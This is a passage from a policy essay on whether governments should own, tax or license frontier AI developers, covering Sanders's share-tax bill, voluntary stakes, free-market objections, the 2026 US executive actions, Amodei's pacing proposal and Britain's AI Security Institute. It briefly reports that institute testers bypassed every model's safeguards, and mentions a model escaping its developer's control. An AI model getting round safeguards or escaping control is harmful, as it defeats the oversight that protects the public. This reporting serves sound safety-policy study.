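Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which might seem to protect them from the tax. If the company matched only its ordinary shares, the fund would get half of the remaining 49.9 per cent, or about 25 per cent of the vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would still elect four of the seven directors and the founders could choose the other three, so the public would own half of the company but could not elect anyone to its board.

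The bill seems to prevent this, because it gives the Treasury half of each class of stock and requires the company to issue the shares regardless of its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both the founders' share and the trust's share as common stock, so the tax should apply to them too. Each of those classes consists of a single share, as Lichtenberg notes, so Anthropic would have to issue a second share in each to the Treasury. The 50.1 per cent belongs to the founders' class as a whole, so the founders and the fund would have 25.05 per cent each.

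| | Today | Tax on ordinary shares only | Tax on every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' general vote | 50.1% | 50.1% | 25.05% |
| Public fund's general vote | None | 24.95% | 50% |
| Other ordinary shareholders' general vote | 49.9% | 24.95% | 24.95% |
| Who elects the four trust directors | The trust | The trust | The trust and the fund, with one share each |

With exactly half of the general vote, the fund could probably elect the three general directors because small shareholders often don't vote, though it could not win if everyone else voted against it. Neither the fund nor the trust could outvote the other on the remaining four directors. Directors of Delaware companies normally stay in office until a successor is elected, so the trust's present choices would remain and the fund could block their replacements.

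The bill overrides the charter's limits on issuing shares, but doesn't expressly change the voting rights that the charter attaches to them. Anthropic could therefore still argue in court that the founders' votes belong only to a company the founders control, so a second share would carry no votes if the Treasury held it. If the court agreed, the fund would be back at about 25 per cent.

If the bill worked as drafted, it would weaken the trust as well as the founders. It would also weaken the OpenAI Foundation, because the Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors through a special class of shares. A commission might protect the public better than either body if it were careful, but it could also carelessly stop the trust from appointing a director who would have voted for more testing.

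### Smaller stakes

According to Roll Call (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. The Trump administration has discussed voluntary stakes instead. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) reports that OpenAI first raised the idea with the White House more than a year before the July 2026 reports, and that President Trump said such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants every leading American developer to give 5 per cent of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend.

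OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn*, 2026). That is about $125 for each American, or about $6 a year if the fund paid out 5 per cent annually. Contributions from other companies would raise the amount, but Tech Times reported in June that Anthropic was not in talks with the administration. Anthropic has instead put about 5 per cent of its shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. Those shares, which Lichtenberg says carry no votes, were worth about $75 billion at the 20 November closing price.

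The votes attached to a 5 per cent stake would do almost nothing for safety, because the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint every director. Supporters of the stake mainly want the public to share in the profit. Some investors see another motive, and one with money in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the idea a "political move" to win favour with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI was offering the shares while the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. Axios expects any such deal to need an act of Congress. The government acquired its stake in Intel under an existing semiconductor law, and no similar law covers AI developers.

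### Whether a dividend makes voters want profit

A public stake gives the government a reason to help AI companies grow, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out. Even 2 per cent of a company worth $3 trillion is worth $60 billion. But the government already has such a reason, because it collects 21 cents in tax on each extra dollar of taxable corporate profit. Including its share of the after-tax profit, it would gain about 25 cents with a 5 per cent stake and about 60 cents with a 50 per cent stake.

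Senator Sanders's bill would give voters a direct financial interest too. The fund would be worth $7 trillion and could begin by paying every American more than $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Suppose Anthropic delayed a model for three months and lost $1.7 billion, and investors treated this as a one-off loss. The fund's half of the company would fall in value by about $850 million, or $2.50 per American. The yearly payment would fall by about 12 cents, which would change hardly anyone's vote.

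By contrast, if a general slowdown took a tenth off the value of every company in the fund, each person would lose about $100 a year for as long as prices stayed down. So a dividend would do little to discourage caution at one company, but might turn voters against a pause across the industry.

Voters would also suffer the harm that caution prevents. Take the earlier example of a month's testing that costs a company $100 million and prevents $500 million of damage, of which the company would have borne $50 million. A public that owned half the company would lose $50 million from the delay but avoid $475 million of harm, made up of the $450 million of damage to outsiders and half of the company's $50 million. It should therefore still want the test, provided that the outsiders are its own citizens. However, people notice a smaller payment but don't notice that an accident has been prevented.

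Many Americans already have this conflict. Eight large companies with significant AI businesses account for more than 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Anyone whose retirement account follows the index gains when these companies do well. A public dividend would extend that interest to people who own no shares.

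The way the bill funds its dividend would add to the pressure. Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, but no payment may require the fund to sell shares, so most of the cash would have to come from company dividends. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the 20 November closing price, so 5 per cent of the fund's half would be about $38 billion a year. Since the other shareholders would receive the same dividend, Anthropic would have to pay out about $75 billion, roughly ten times its yearly operating profit at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Chipmakers could contribute more. The bill makes solvency, not profit, one of the commission's goals, but politicians who had promised the payments would still have good reason to want quicker profits.

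### Staff and compensation

A government can take over a company's shares, computers and models, but it can't make the researchers stay, and it would need them to retrain the models. Schneier and Sanders would nevertheless bring pay into line with the civil service. They answer the objection that researchers would leave by saying that those who care about the mission would be returning to it. The others could leave, if any private laboratory could still afford to pay them much more.

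That reply works only in a general crash, when every AI company is cutting salaries and a secure public job might look attractive. In November 2026, a researcher who disliked a government salary could have gone to Google DeepMind or Meta. The government could reduce the problem by copying Los Alamos, where a contractor employs the staff outside the civil service pay scale. But the two authors reject the industry's highest salaries, so the laboratories they propose would probably lose some of their best-paid people.

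Senator Sanders's bill does not limit salaries at the companies, but it caps pay for the commission's staff at a federal grade worth less than $200,000 a year. Commissioners could not have worked for an AI company in the previous two years, and could not join one for five years after leaving. These rules would reduce conflicts of interest, but they would also exclude or discourage many of the people who understand frontier models best.

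The cost of a full takeover depends heavily on when it happens. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually set this at fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time. At that price, Anthropic and OpenAI would have cost about $2.4 trillion together in late November 2026, using OpenAI's March valuation. This is about twelve times the research portfolio that Schneier and Sanders mention. Congress would also have to authorise the seizure. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills on his own authority.

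After a crash, the government might owe shareholders almost nothing. In 2008 it demanded nearly 80 per cent of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. A federal judge later found the demand unlawful but awarded the shareholders no money, because without the loan they would have lost everything. An appeals court then threw out the finding because the claim belonged to AIG itself. But a government that took over Anthropic before bankruptcy would inherit its roughly $900 billion of commitments, some of which a bankruptcy court could let a new owner abandon.

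The senator's bill offers no compensation, because it treats the transfer of shares as a tax. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge this as unconstitutional. They could cite a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it made them hand over. The government could answer that a tax paid in shares is still a tax. If it lost, it would have to return the shares or pay their market value, which could reach $7 trillion by the senator's estimate.

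## The case against any government stake

Some opponents would reject a public stake even if the companies gave the shares away. Adam Thierer, who wrote the R Street Institute's June 2026 essay, objects to everything from full nationalisation to voluntary profit-sharing, because each would let officials influence decisions that he wants competing companies to make. Analysts at several other free-market organisations agree. So does David Sacks, the Trump administration's former chief AI adviser, who criticised the idea while the president was considering it (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Their case is mostly about prosperity and freedom. Thierer does not discuss catastrophic accidents, but several of his arguments have consequences for safety, and some of these also count against private ownership.

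### Choosing technologies too early

Thierer describes a market as a way of discovering what works. Companies try different designs, many fail, and investors move their money to the ones that succeed. A government that owns part of a company has a reason to send it contracts and computing power. Private investors then back the same company, so developers with different ideas struggle to raise money, and if officials chose the wrong design, it takes longer to discover the mistake.

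In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, a Cato Institute article, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) think this danger is greatest while an industry is young. They compare AI in 2026 to the internet in 1996, and recall headlines about Yahoo having won web search and MySpace possibly being a permanent monopoly. A government with shares in either company would have had a reason to protect it from Google or Facebook.

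The same argument applies to safety research. Nobody yet knows how to make a model follow its specification reliably, so it helps if laboratories try different methods. If the state put most of the country's money behind one method and it failed, there would be fewer alternatives. But companies in a market choose the methods that customers will pay for, which may not be the safest ones. They also learn through failure, which is tolerable when investors lose their money but much less so when a model helps criminals shut down hospitals.

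A public stake can avoid choosing a winner, as Senator Sanders's bill and Sam Altman's proposal would by treating today's large companies equally. But either plan would give the government a financial interest in protecting those companies from newcomers too small to be in the fund.

### Companies that court politicians

A company gains a lot from pleasing a shareholder that can also award contracts and change the law. Its executives therefore spend more time on officials and less on users, and a well-connected company can survive with a worse product. Safety could also suffer, because a manager who depends on a minister's goodwill might release a model in time for an election or keep quiet about a test result that would embarrass the minister.

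Thierer quotes two publications of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, as evidence of political interference in state-owned companies. He quotes the OECD as writing, in its guidelines for governing these companies, that they "suffer from" political interference, but the OECD wrote that they "may suffer" from it. The guidelines also warn of the opposite danger, a passive state owner that leaves insiders free to serve themselves, and take no position on whether public or private ownership is better. Thierer's other quotation, that state-owned companies "remain vulnerable" to being used for patronage and political finance, is accurate.

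A survey in the OECD's *State-Owned Enterprises and Corruption* is better evidence than either quotation. Of 347 senior officials and board members at state-owned companies, 42 per cent reported corrupt or irregular practices in their company during the previous three years. The survey didn't cover private companies, so it can't show that they behave better. More usefully, respondents at companies with public policy goals reported more pressure to break rules than those at purely commercial ones, and said their companies took fewer steps to avoid known risks. A state laboratory with a mission to protect the public would belong to the first group. However, the survey measured perceptions of corruption, and skipping a safety test is a different kind of failure.

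Many governments have since banned state-owned companies from financing political parties, according to the OECD (2025), which also finds that listing on a stock market and having private shareholders tend to raise standards. A public stake in a listed company such as Anthropic would therefore probably carry less risk than a wholly owned agency. This weakens Thierer's argument, because he treats all forms of public ownership as versions of the same mistake.

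Private AI companies already court governments. OpenAI, for example, offered shares to reduce political pressure in Washington, according to a report cited in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, which shares Thierer's position, complains that AI companies are helping to design the government's new role, citing OpenAI's proposals for public wealth funds and wage supports. Thierer could answer that companies seek favour because the government already regulates them and buys from them, and that a public stake would give them another reason. That is plausible, but it means that private ownership at best reduces favour-seeking.

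### When the owner is also the regulator

A government stake could also weaken safety enforcement more directly. Huddleston and DeHaven warn that a regulator may hesitate to apply a rule that would lower the value of a company the government partly owns. Suppose an inspector finds a dangerous flaw in Anthropic's main model, and withdrawing the model would cut the company's value of about $1.5 trillion by a tenth. A public fund with half the shares would lose $75 billion, and one with 5 per cent would lose $7.5 billion. The inspector's superiors may work for a president who has promised voters a dividend from that fund. Enforcement would then be weakest when it would cost the fund the most money. The OECD's guidelines support this concern by mentioning friction within government when regulators act against companies that the state controls.

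Thierer also relies on Alfred Kahn, an economist who under President Carter ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that set American airline routes and fares. Kahn wrote that a commission responsible for an industry's performance is under constant pressure to protect the companies it regulates, and comes to equate the public's interest with theirs. Economists call this regulatory capture. Thierer presents the two remarks as one passage, but a collection of quotations on his former blog, Technology Liberation Front (2010), places them 34 pages apart in Kahn's book. Because both are about commissions that supervise private companies, they are evidence against regulation, which Thierer recommends as an alternative to ownership, at least as much as against a public stake.

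The airline board was a clear case of capture. It admitted no new major airline between 1938 and the 1970s, and usually made all carriers on a route charge the same fare. Kahn decided that abolishing it was the only effective remedy. Congress abolished it but kept the Federal Aviation Administration, a separate agency responsible for safety. The episode is a good argument for free entry and free prices. For AI, it suggests keeping the safety regulator separate from any body that has to make the industry prosper.

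A protected company may even spend more on quality than a competitive one. Kahn, in *The Economics of Regulation*, observes that a regulated monopolist can recover the cost of better service through its prices, and so might provide too much of it. Similarly, a developer with a secure income might be more willing to pay for longer testing than one in a price war. Kahn doubted that such motives were as reliable as competition. Part of his reasoning doesn't carry over to AI, because electricity customers notice a power failure at once and complain, while a model's users may not notice a dangerous flaw until someone exploits it.

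### The steel plant in Illinois

Thierer's main American example of interference is the golden share in U.S. Steel. He writes that the Trump administration used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He expects officials with stakes in AI companies to apply similar pressure.

The government obtained the share in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share lets the government veto the closure or idling of plants and appoint one director, and it has no expiry date, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*. That September, U.S. Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, warned the company that President Trump would use the veto, and U.S. Steel reversed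 the decision about two weeks after announcing it.

Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing* (2025) confirms most of Thierer's account, but attributes the claim that the threat worked to the White House. The company would not discuss it. U.S. Steel had promised not to lay off the plant's roughly 800 workers or cut their pay. The report does not call the plant unprofitable. In December the company began to restart a blast furnace there, and its chief executive expected to run the mill profitably, according to U.S. Steel's *U. S. Steel to Restart Granite City's Blast Furnace B* (2025). U.S. Steel's *U. S. Steel Restarts Granite City's Blast Furnace B* (2026) reports that it had hired about 400 people for the furnace by the following March. The restart does not prove that processing slabs was profitable in September, but Thierer's description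 of the plant needs more support than he gives it.

His broader point still holds, because the threat of a veto was apparently enough. The *Harvard Law Review* article presents this flexibility as an advantage, since a company accepts the share by agreement and can try to persuade officials not to use their veto. Someone worried about AI safety might also welcome a minister's power to stop a release within days.

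The government's golden share in U.S. Steel lets it veto decisions to stop certain activities. A golden share on similar terms could let officials block an AI developer from withdrawing a dangerous model or pausing its training if they thought this would eliminate jobs or help China. A golden share meant for safety should therefore let the government veto releases but not withdrawals.

### Norway's fund and the price of independence

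When critics warn of political interference, supporters of public stakes often point to Norway's oil fund, which is worth about $2 trillion. The finance ministry sets the fund's rules, with parliament's approval, and the central bank makes the investments. The fund invests only abroad. It owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares on average, and can't hold more than 10 per cent of the votes in any listed company. A Norwegian minister who wanted a favour from one of these companies would need the central bank's cooperation, and even then the fund would have too few votes to force the company to comply.

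An American AI fund could copy the independent manager and the limit on votes of Norway's fund, but not its distance from the companies it owns, because the American government regulates AI companies and buys from them. Even a well-insulated public owner may relax its principles when they threaten valuable holdings. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules under which the fund sells shares in certain companies, partly out of concern that the rules would force it to sell large American technology companies.

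A fund designed this way would address much of Thierer's objection, but it would do little for safety. The limits that stop a minister from demanding favours would also stop the fund from delaying a dangerous model. Senator Sanders's fund would have enough votes to influence safety decisions, but the same votes would let it interfere in other decisions. It is hard to give a public shareholder more power over releases while keeping it independent of politics.

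### Steering what a model says

A government stake in a language model's developer differs from a stake in a steel company because the product is speech. If a government used its board seats to change the model's specification, millions of users could receive different answers without knowing why. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table* warns that future administrations would inherit this power. Huddleston and DeHaven add that a government shareholder might gain access to what people ask a chatbot in private.

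Thierer's evidence comes from broadcasting. Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened television stations' licences over coverage of the Iran war and jokes about President Trump. But Carr could do this without the government owning shares in the stations, so the example is a better argument against licensing AI companies than against owning them.

This argument is mainly about whether a model would serve the public's values, but it also matters for safety in two ways. Officials who can make a model refuse more requests can also make it accept more, including requests for help with cyberattacks. And if there are several independent developers, researchers can compare their models and notice when one has changed. A private owner can also steer a model, as Elon Musk could at xAI, but users can then switch to another company's model. Switching would protect them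 less if the government had directors on every company's board.

### Competition and the country's position

Thierer argues that investors will put in less money if they expect officials to take part of the profit or overrule managers. Companies would then build fewer data centres and try fewer ideas, and the United States would lose ground to China. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argues that America cannot beat a state-controlled system by copying it. A country that falls behind also has less influence over how others use the technology, which matters for safety if that country would have been careful in the lead.

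Thierer counts long reviews before release as a disadvantage of nationalisation, but someone who fears the next model would want them. Schneier and Sanders point out that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared what companies like Google would do with AI, and argue that both new companies then gave in to the same market incentives. Competition may improve models while weakening safety incentives.

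Competition can punish careless companies with bankruptcy. The International Center for Law & Economics expects a government that owns shares in a failing developer to rescue it, and the OECD's guidelines also list protection from bankruptcy among the problems of state ownership. Managers who know that the treasury will save the company after a serious accident have less reason to prevent one.

### Taxes, liability and existing law

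Instead of public ownership, Thierer briefly suggests broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. Huddleston and DeHaven go into more detail. They would first ask what existing law covers, avoid a patchwork of state rules, and restrict the government's own use of data and AI. Any new rules would deal with particular abuses, such as fraud or cyberattacks.

Taxes can share the wealth from AI without giving officials a vote in any company, so they remove much of the reason for the government to take a stake for its dividends. They do little for safety unless they rise with the danger a company creates, which a general tax on profits doesn't do.

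Liability gives companies a reason to prevent damage they expect to pay for. It works best for harm that is moderate in size and easy to trace. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. Society should be willing to spend up to $10 billion to remove that risk. But if the company is worth $1.5 trillion, its expected loss is at most $1.5 billion, even if every victim wins in court, because its shareholders can lose only what they invested. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the limit of the policy. Lawsuits also couldn't compensate for a disaster that killed most of the people entitled to sue.

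Rules against particular abuses have a similar gap. A government can use them to punish a fraudster after the crime, but they may not reach a hacker abroad. They also don't apply to a model that escapes its developer's control before anyone outside has used it. To prevent such harm, a government would have to require tests during development and be able to block a release. Thierer's phrase "generally applicable regulations" could cover such a law, but he lists extensive reviews and licensing among the reasons to reject nationalisation.

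## The case for public control without ownership

In the United States, a private company can design an airliner and profit from selling it, but no airline may fly passengers in it until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design. Supporters of public control without ownership want something similar for AI. Developers would keep their shareholders, directors and profits, but would lose the right to decide alone when a model is safe enough to train or release. If the state can correct weak safety incentives this way, it doesn't need to spend trillions of dollars on shares.

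### The levers of soft nationalisation

In 2024, Cheng and Katzke, researchers at the think tank Convergence Analysis, described how such control might grow. They expected the American government to tighten its hold on AI companies one measure at a time as its national security worries grew, and called this process soft nationalisation. They listed thirteen sets of measures in four groups, each running from mild to severe.

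| Group | A mild measure | A severe measure |
|---|---|---|
| Management | An official stationed inside the company | Government choice of executives |
| Operations | Reports on large training runs | A ban on training above a set size |
| Security | Rules for protecting model weights | Compulsory government employment for key researchers |
| Finance | A minority stake | Purchase of the whole company |

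The label is very broad. It covers several milder measures that are ordinary regulation, comparable to bank inspections, which nobody calls partial nationalisation. It also covers financial measures, including the public ownership stakes that other supporters of control want to avoid.

Cheng and Katzke gave several reasons why officials would prefer these levers to a takeover. American policymakers tend to believe that private competition produced the country's lead in AI, and would not want to endanger it. Buying companies as large as Google or Microsoft would be close to impossible, and their AI laboratories are hard to separate from the rest of the business. Above all, a government worried about security has specific aims, such as keeping a model away from China, and can achieve them without running a company. They thought full nationalisation possible, but only as a last resort. These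 obstacles would matter less if the government were frightened enough. For example, a president who believed a private laboratory was months from building something uncontrollable would probably not be put off by the difficulty of separating it from its parent company.

Their account is a forecast, and they were careful not to recommend any of the measures. They expected the American government to refuse to slow AI development without an international agreement that included China. A state could therefore use many of these measures to protect its lead without making the companies any more careful.

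### A fine after harm and a licence before release

Public control changes a company's safety incentive only if it changes what the company gains by waiting. In the earlier example, a company could spend a month and $100 million on tests that would prevent an expected $500 million of damage, of which it would bear $50 million itself. Suppose this expected damage comes from a one in 20 chance of a $10 billion disaster, in which the company would lose $1 billion and outsiders would lose $9 billion.

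A law could fine the company $9 billion if the disaster happened. If the company were sure to be caught, releasing the model now would cost it an expected $500 million, so it would run the tests. But if prosecutors could prove its responsibility only one time in ten, the expected fine would be $45 million. Releasing now would then cost an expected $95 million, slightly less than the tests, so the company would release the model. A fine's effect also depends on the managers' own estimate of the danger. Managers who thought the disaster ten times less likely would release the model even if they were sure to be caught. And a fine, like a lawsuit, can't take more than the company is worth.

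Under a licensing law, the company can't release the model or earn anything from it until a regulator approves it, so it has to pass the tests to get the revenue. If better preparation would bring approval a month sooner, the company would spend up to $100 million on it, even if its managers didn't believe in the danger. The regulator acts before any disaster, so it doesn't have to prove who caused one. Licensing gives the state roughly the same power over every developer's releases that a golden share could give it over one developer's.

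The drawback is that the company now aims to win approval, which is the same as aiming for safety only if the regulator's tests are good. Good tests need skilled staff and time. An article in Lawfare on an early plan for American testing questioned whether the government's testing centre had the resources, noting that companies had recently released six models in three months. A regulator may also be too strict and hold back a harmless model that would have helped people. This mistake is likely because officials usually get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for a benefit they delayed, though someone who fears the next model may consider it less harmful than approving a dangerous one.

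A licence for release also comes too late for some dangers. Before any regulator has seen a model, its developer can use it for internal research and thieves can steal its weights. To cover these cases, the state would also need authority over training and internal use. In America only Congress could create such powers securely. Agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, answer comments and defend the rule in court, which can take years, while a frontier model is out of date within months.

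### What the American government did in 2026

The American government acted in 2026 without a new law. In April Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do to computer systems, and on 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is narrower than most descriptions of it. The director of the National Security Agency, which specialises in codes and computer networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. Those partners may get the model before the public does, so the 30 days do not necessarily fall just before public release.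 Because the tests measure only cyber capabilities, the order does not cover a model that is bad at hacking but good at designing pathogens.

The order also states that it should not be read as authorising compulsory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president could not lawfully have created a compulsory scheme anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

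Ten days later the Commerce Department did impose a licence requirement on one company, Anthropic, which had launched Fable 5 three days before. In a confidential letter, the department told Anthropic that it now needed an export licence to give any foreign national, even one inside the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. The public learned the wording only when Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter shows that the Commerce Department issued the order, but not who in the government decided on it.

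The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis was weak. American export law treats handing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is released. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights, and the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign laboratories copy models by sending them huge numbers of questions and training on the answers, but the existing rules don't count potential access as a release. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

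OpenAI had meanwhile taken a different course, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for the limit, and Sam Altman told users the company had planned an open launch. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did not want such arrangements to become permanent but considered cooperation the best way to a wider release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

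Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who was allowed to read it. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two are not independent.)

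These events fit Cheng and Katzke's forecast well. In less than four weeks, the government delayed or withdrew the newest models of the two leading developers without buying any shares in either. This is evidence against the claim that the state must own an AI company to stop a release.

### Democratic oversight or executive discretion

President Trump won an election and his officials answer to him, so these interventions had some democratic basis. They may also have been right. The Center for American Progress, which opposes most of what the administration does, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same.

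Democratic oversight requires more than an elected person at the top. Voters and their representatives need to know the rule, learn how officials applied it, and be able to reverse the result. Congress passed no law on which models the government may hold back. The test for which models count is classified, and it was the press that made the letter to Anthropic public. Senators had to write to the administration to ask what was in its framework. The courts were the most promising check, but the only suit the *Harvard Law Review* mentions came from an outside company, eleven days after the letter. On most of these points, the events of 2026 look like executive discretion. Critics on the right agreed with those on the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as an involuntary licensing regime in practice, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*,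 from the British defence institute RUSI, describes decisions about access to models as moving quietly out of open politics.

Some of the secrecy is defensible. If the National Security Agency published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the procedure, the time limits, the grounds for refusal and the names of the models it had held back.

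This matters for safety as well as for accountability. A licence encourages better safety work because that work can earn the company approval. A company that doesn't know the standard can't work towards it, though it can still try to improve its relations with the White House. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the system behind the June withdrawal as arbitrary and acting only after the event, and suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Nobody outside the government can rule this out, and that uncertainty alone gives other developers a good reason to keep officials happy.

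Official discretion also endangers a model's values. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which may at first serve the public and later restrict speech. The Center for American Progress suggests that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release, or give one political party early access before an election. A government could do either without owning shares. Those who reject a public stake because it would let politicians steer models should be just as worried about licensing without written rules.

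The Center proposes a statute that would let the president restrict a model temporarily. He would have to disclose the restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. The Center regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such a law. Officials could still act within days, but they would have to defend the decision afterwards.

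### Amodei's outline and the charge of capture

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed his own law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its five principles are compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the general pace of development. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that the audits would be independent and that the government could block training as well as releases. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

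The evaluators would have much the same access as employees. They would most resemble the American nuclear regulator's resident inspectors, who are based permanently at power plants. Someone inside the company can notice that a team has skipped a test or that a model behaved strangely during training, whereas an outside tester sees a finished model for a few weeks. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

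The speed limit deals with the danger that a release licence misses. If each model helps to build a better one, progress could become too fast for anyone to check. Amodei would therefore make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successor. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has voluntarily started with 14 days and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström, a longstanding critic of the race to build such systems, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. He considers the 14 days almost worthless (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

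The gap between 14 days and 90 is perhaps the proposal's best argument for public control. A company that waits alone gives its rivals time to overtake it, so it waits only briefly. If the law makes all of them wait, none falls behind an American competitor by waiting. A mission clause cannot achieve this, because a charter binds only one company.

David Sacks, who also opposes public stakes, calls the plan regulatory capture. In October he had objected to a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. He said it would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold does reach ever smaller companies. Compliance also takes up a larger share of their budgets.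 If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's annual sales at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, but a fifth of the budget of a start-up that spends $100 million a year. The free-market American Enterprise Institute likewise warns in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that licensing can protect established companies from the next generation of competitors.

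Amodei's terms address part of this. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can mostly exceed, and he would not let companies escape liability by showing that they complied with it. A company trying to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points. The wait between models would also burden the leaders most, since a start-up two years behind has no frontier model to hold back. Sacks's complaint about the threshold is a good one, but Congress could address it by raising the figure each year or by exempting companies with small research budgets.

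The charge still has some merit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. When the largest companies in an industry all ask for the same rules, the rules may well benefit them, and a shared slowdown could save each of them a lot of money on computing. But a law can benefit the companies that proposed it and still prevent disasters. Congress would do better to look at who sets the threshold, who chooses and pays the evaluators, and whether officials can leave for jobs at the companies they inspected.

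### A public tester in Britain

Britain has built the testing part of this system but does not compel companies to submit their models. Its government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute belongs to a government department and owns no part of any developer. Companies give it access to their models by agreement, sometimes before release. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release, and published reports on the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development.

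It has also published its testing software, which is free for anyone to use, and a December 2025 survey of trends based on tests of more than 30 models. Its researchers got around the safeguards of every system they tested, but reported that this had become much harder. An expert needed about ten minutes to find a general method for extracting dangerous biological information from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Developers who receive such findings can fix the weaknesses before criminals find them. The state got this useful safety work done without buying a laboratory. The institute has also hired experienced researchers from the companies, which suggests that some of the experts who would leave a nationalised developer might still work for a public inspector.

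However, the institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model, allow enough time for testing, or delay a release if the results are bad. A developer that dislikes its reports could stop cooperating, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful. Its findings affect a company's payoff mainly through embarrassment and the cost of fixing the problems it finds. That is enough when the fix is cheap, but probably not when the honest response would be to give up a quarter's sales.

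The institute also depends on a foreign government, because most of the models it wants to test come from American companies. Conner asks whether Washington's secret framework stops developers from sharing models with other countries. If it does, the British could lose early access even when a company wants to give it. A country without its own frontier developer cannot nationalise one, so most of the control it can hope for comes from access agreements and rules for its home market.

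### A public option

A state that doesn't want to buy an AI company can instead build a model that competes with the private ones. This is called a "public option", a term from the 2009 American debate about a government health insurance plan that people could have chosen instead of a private one. Swiss universities have tried this on a small scale with a model called Apertus. The existing companies stay private, so the government owes them no compensation.

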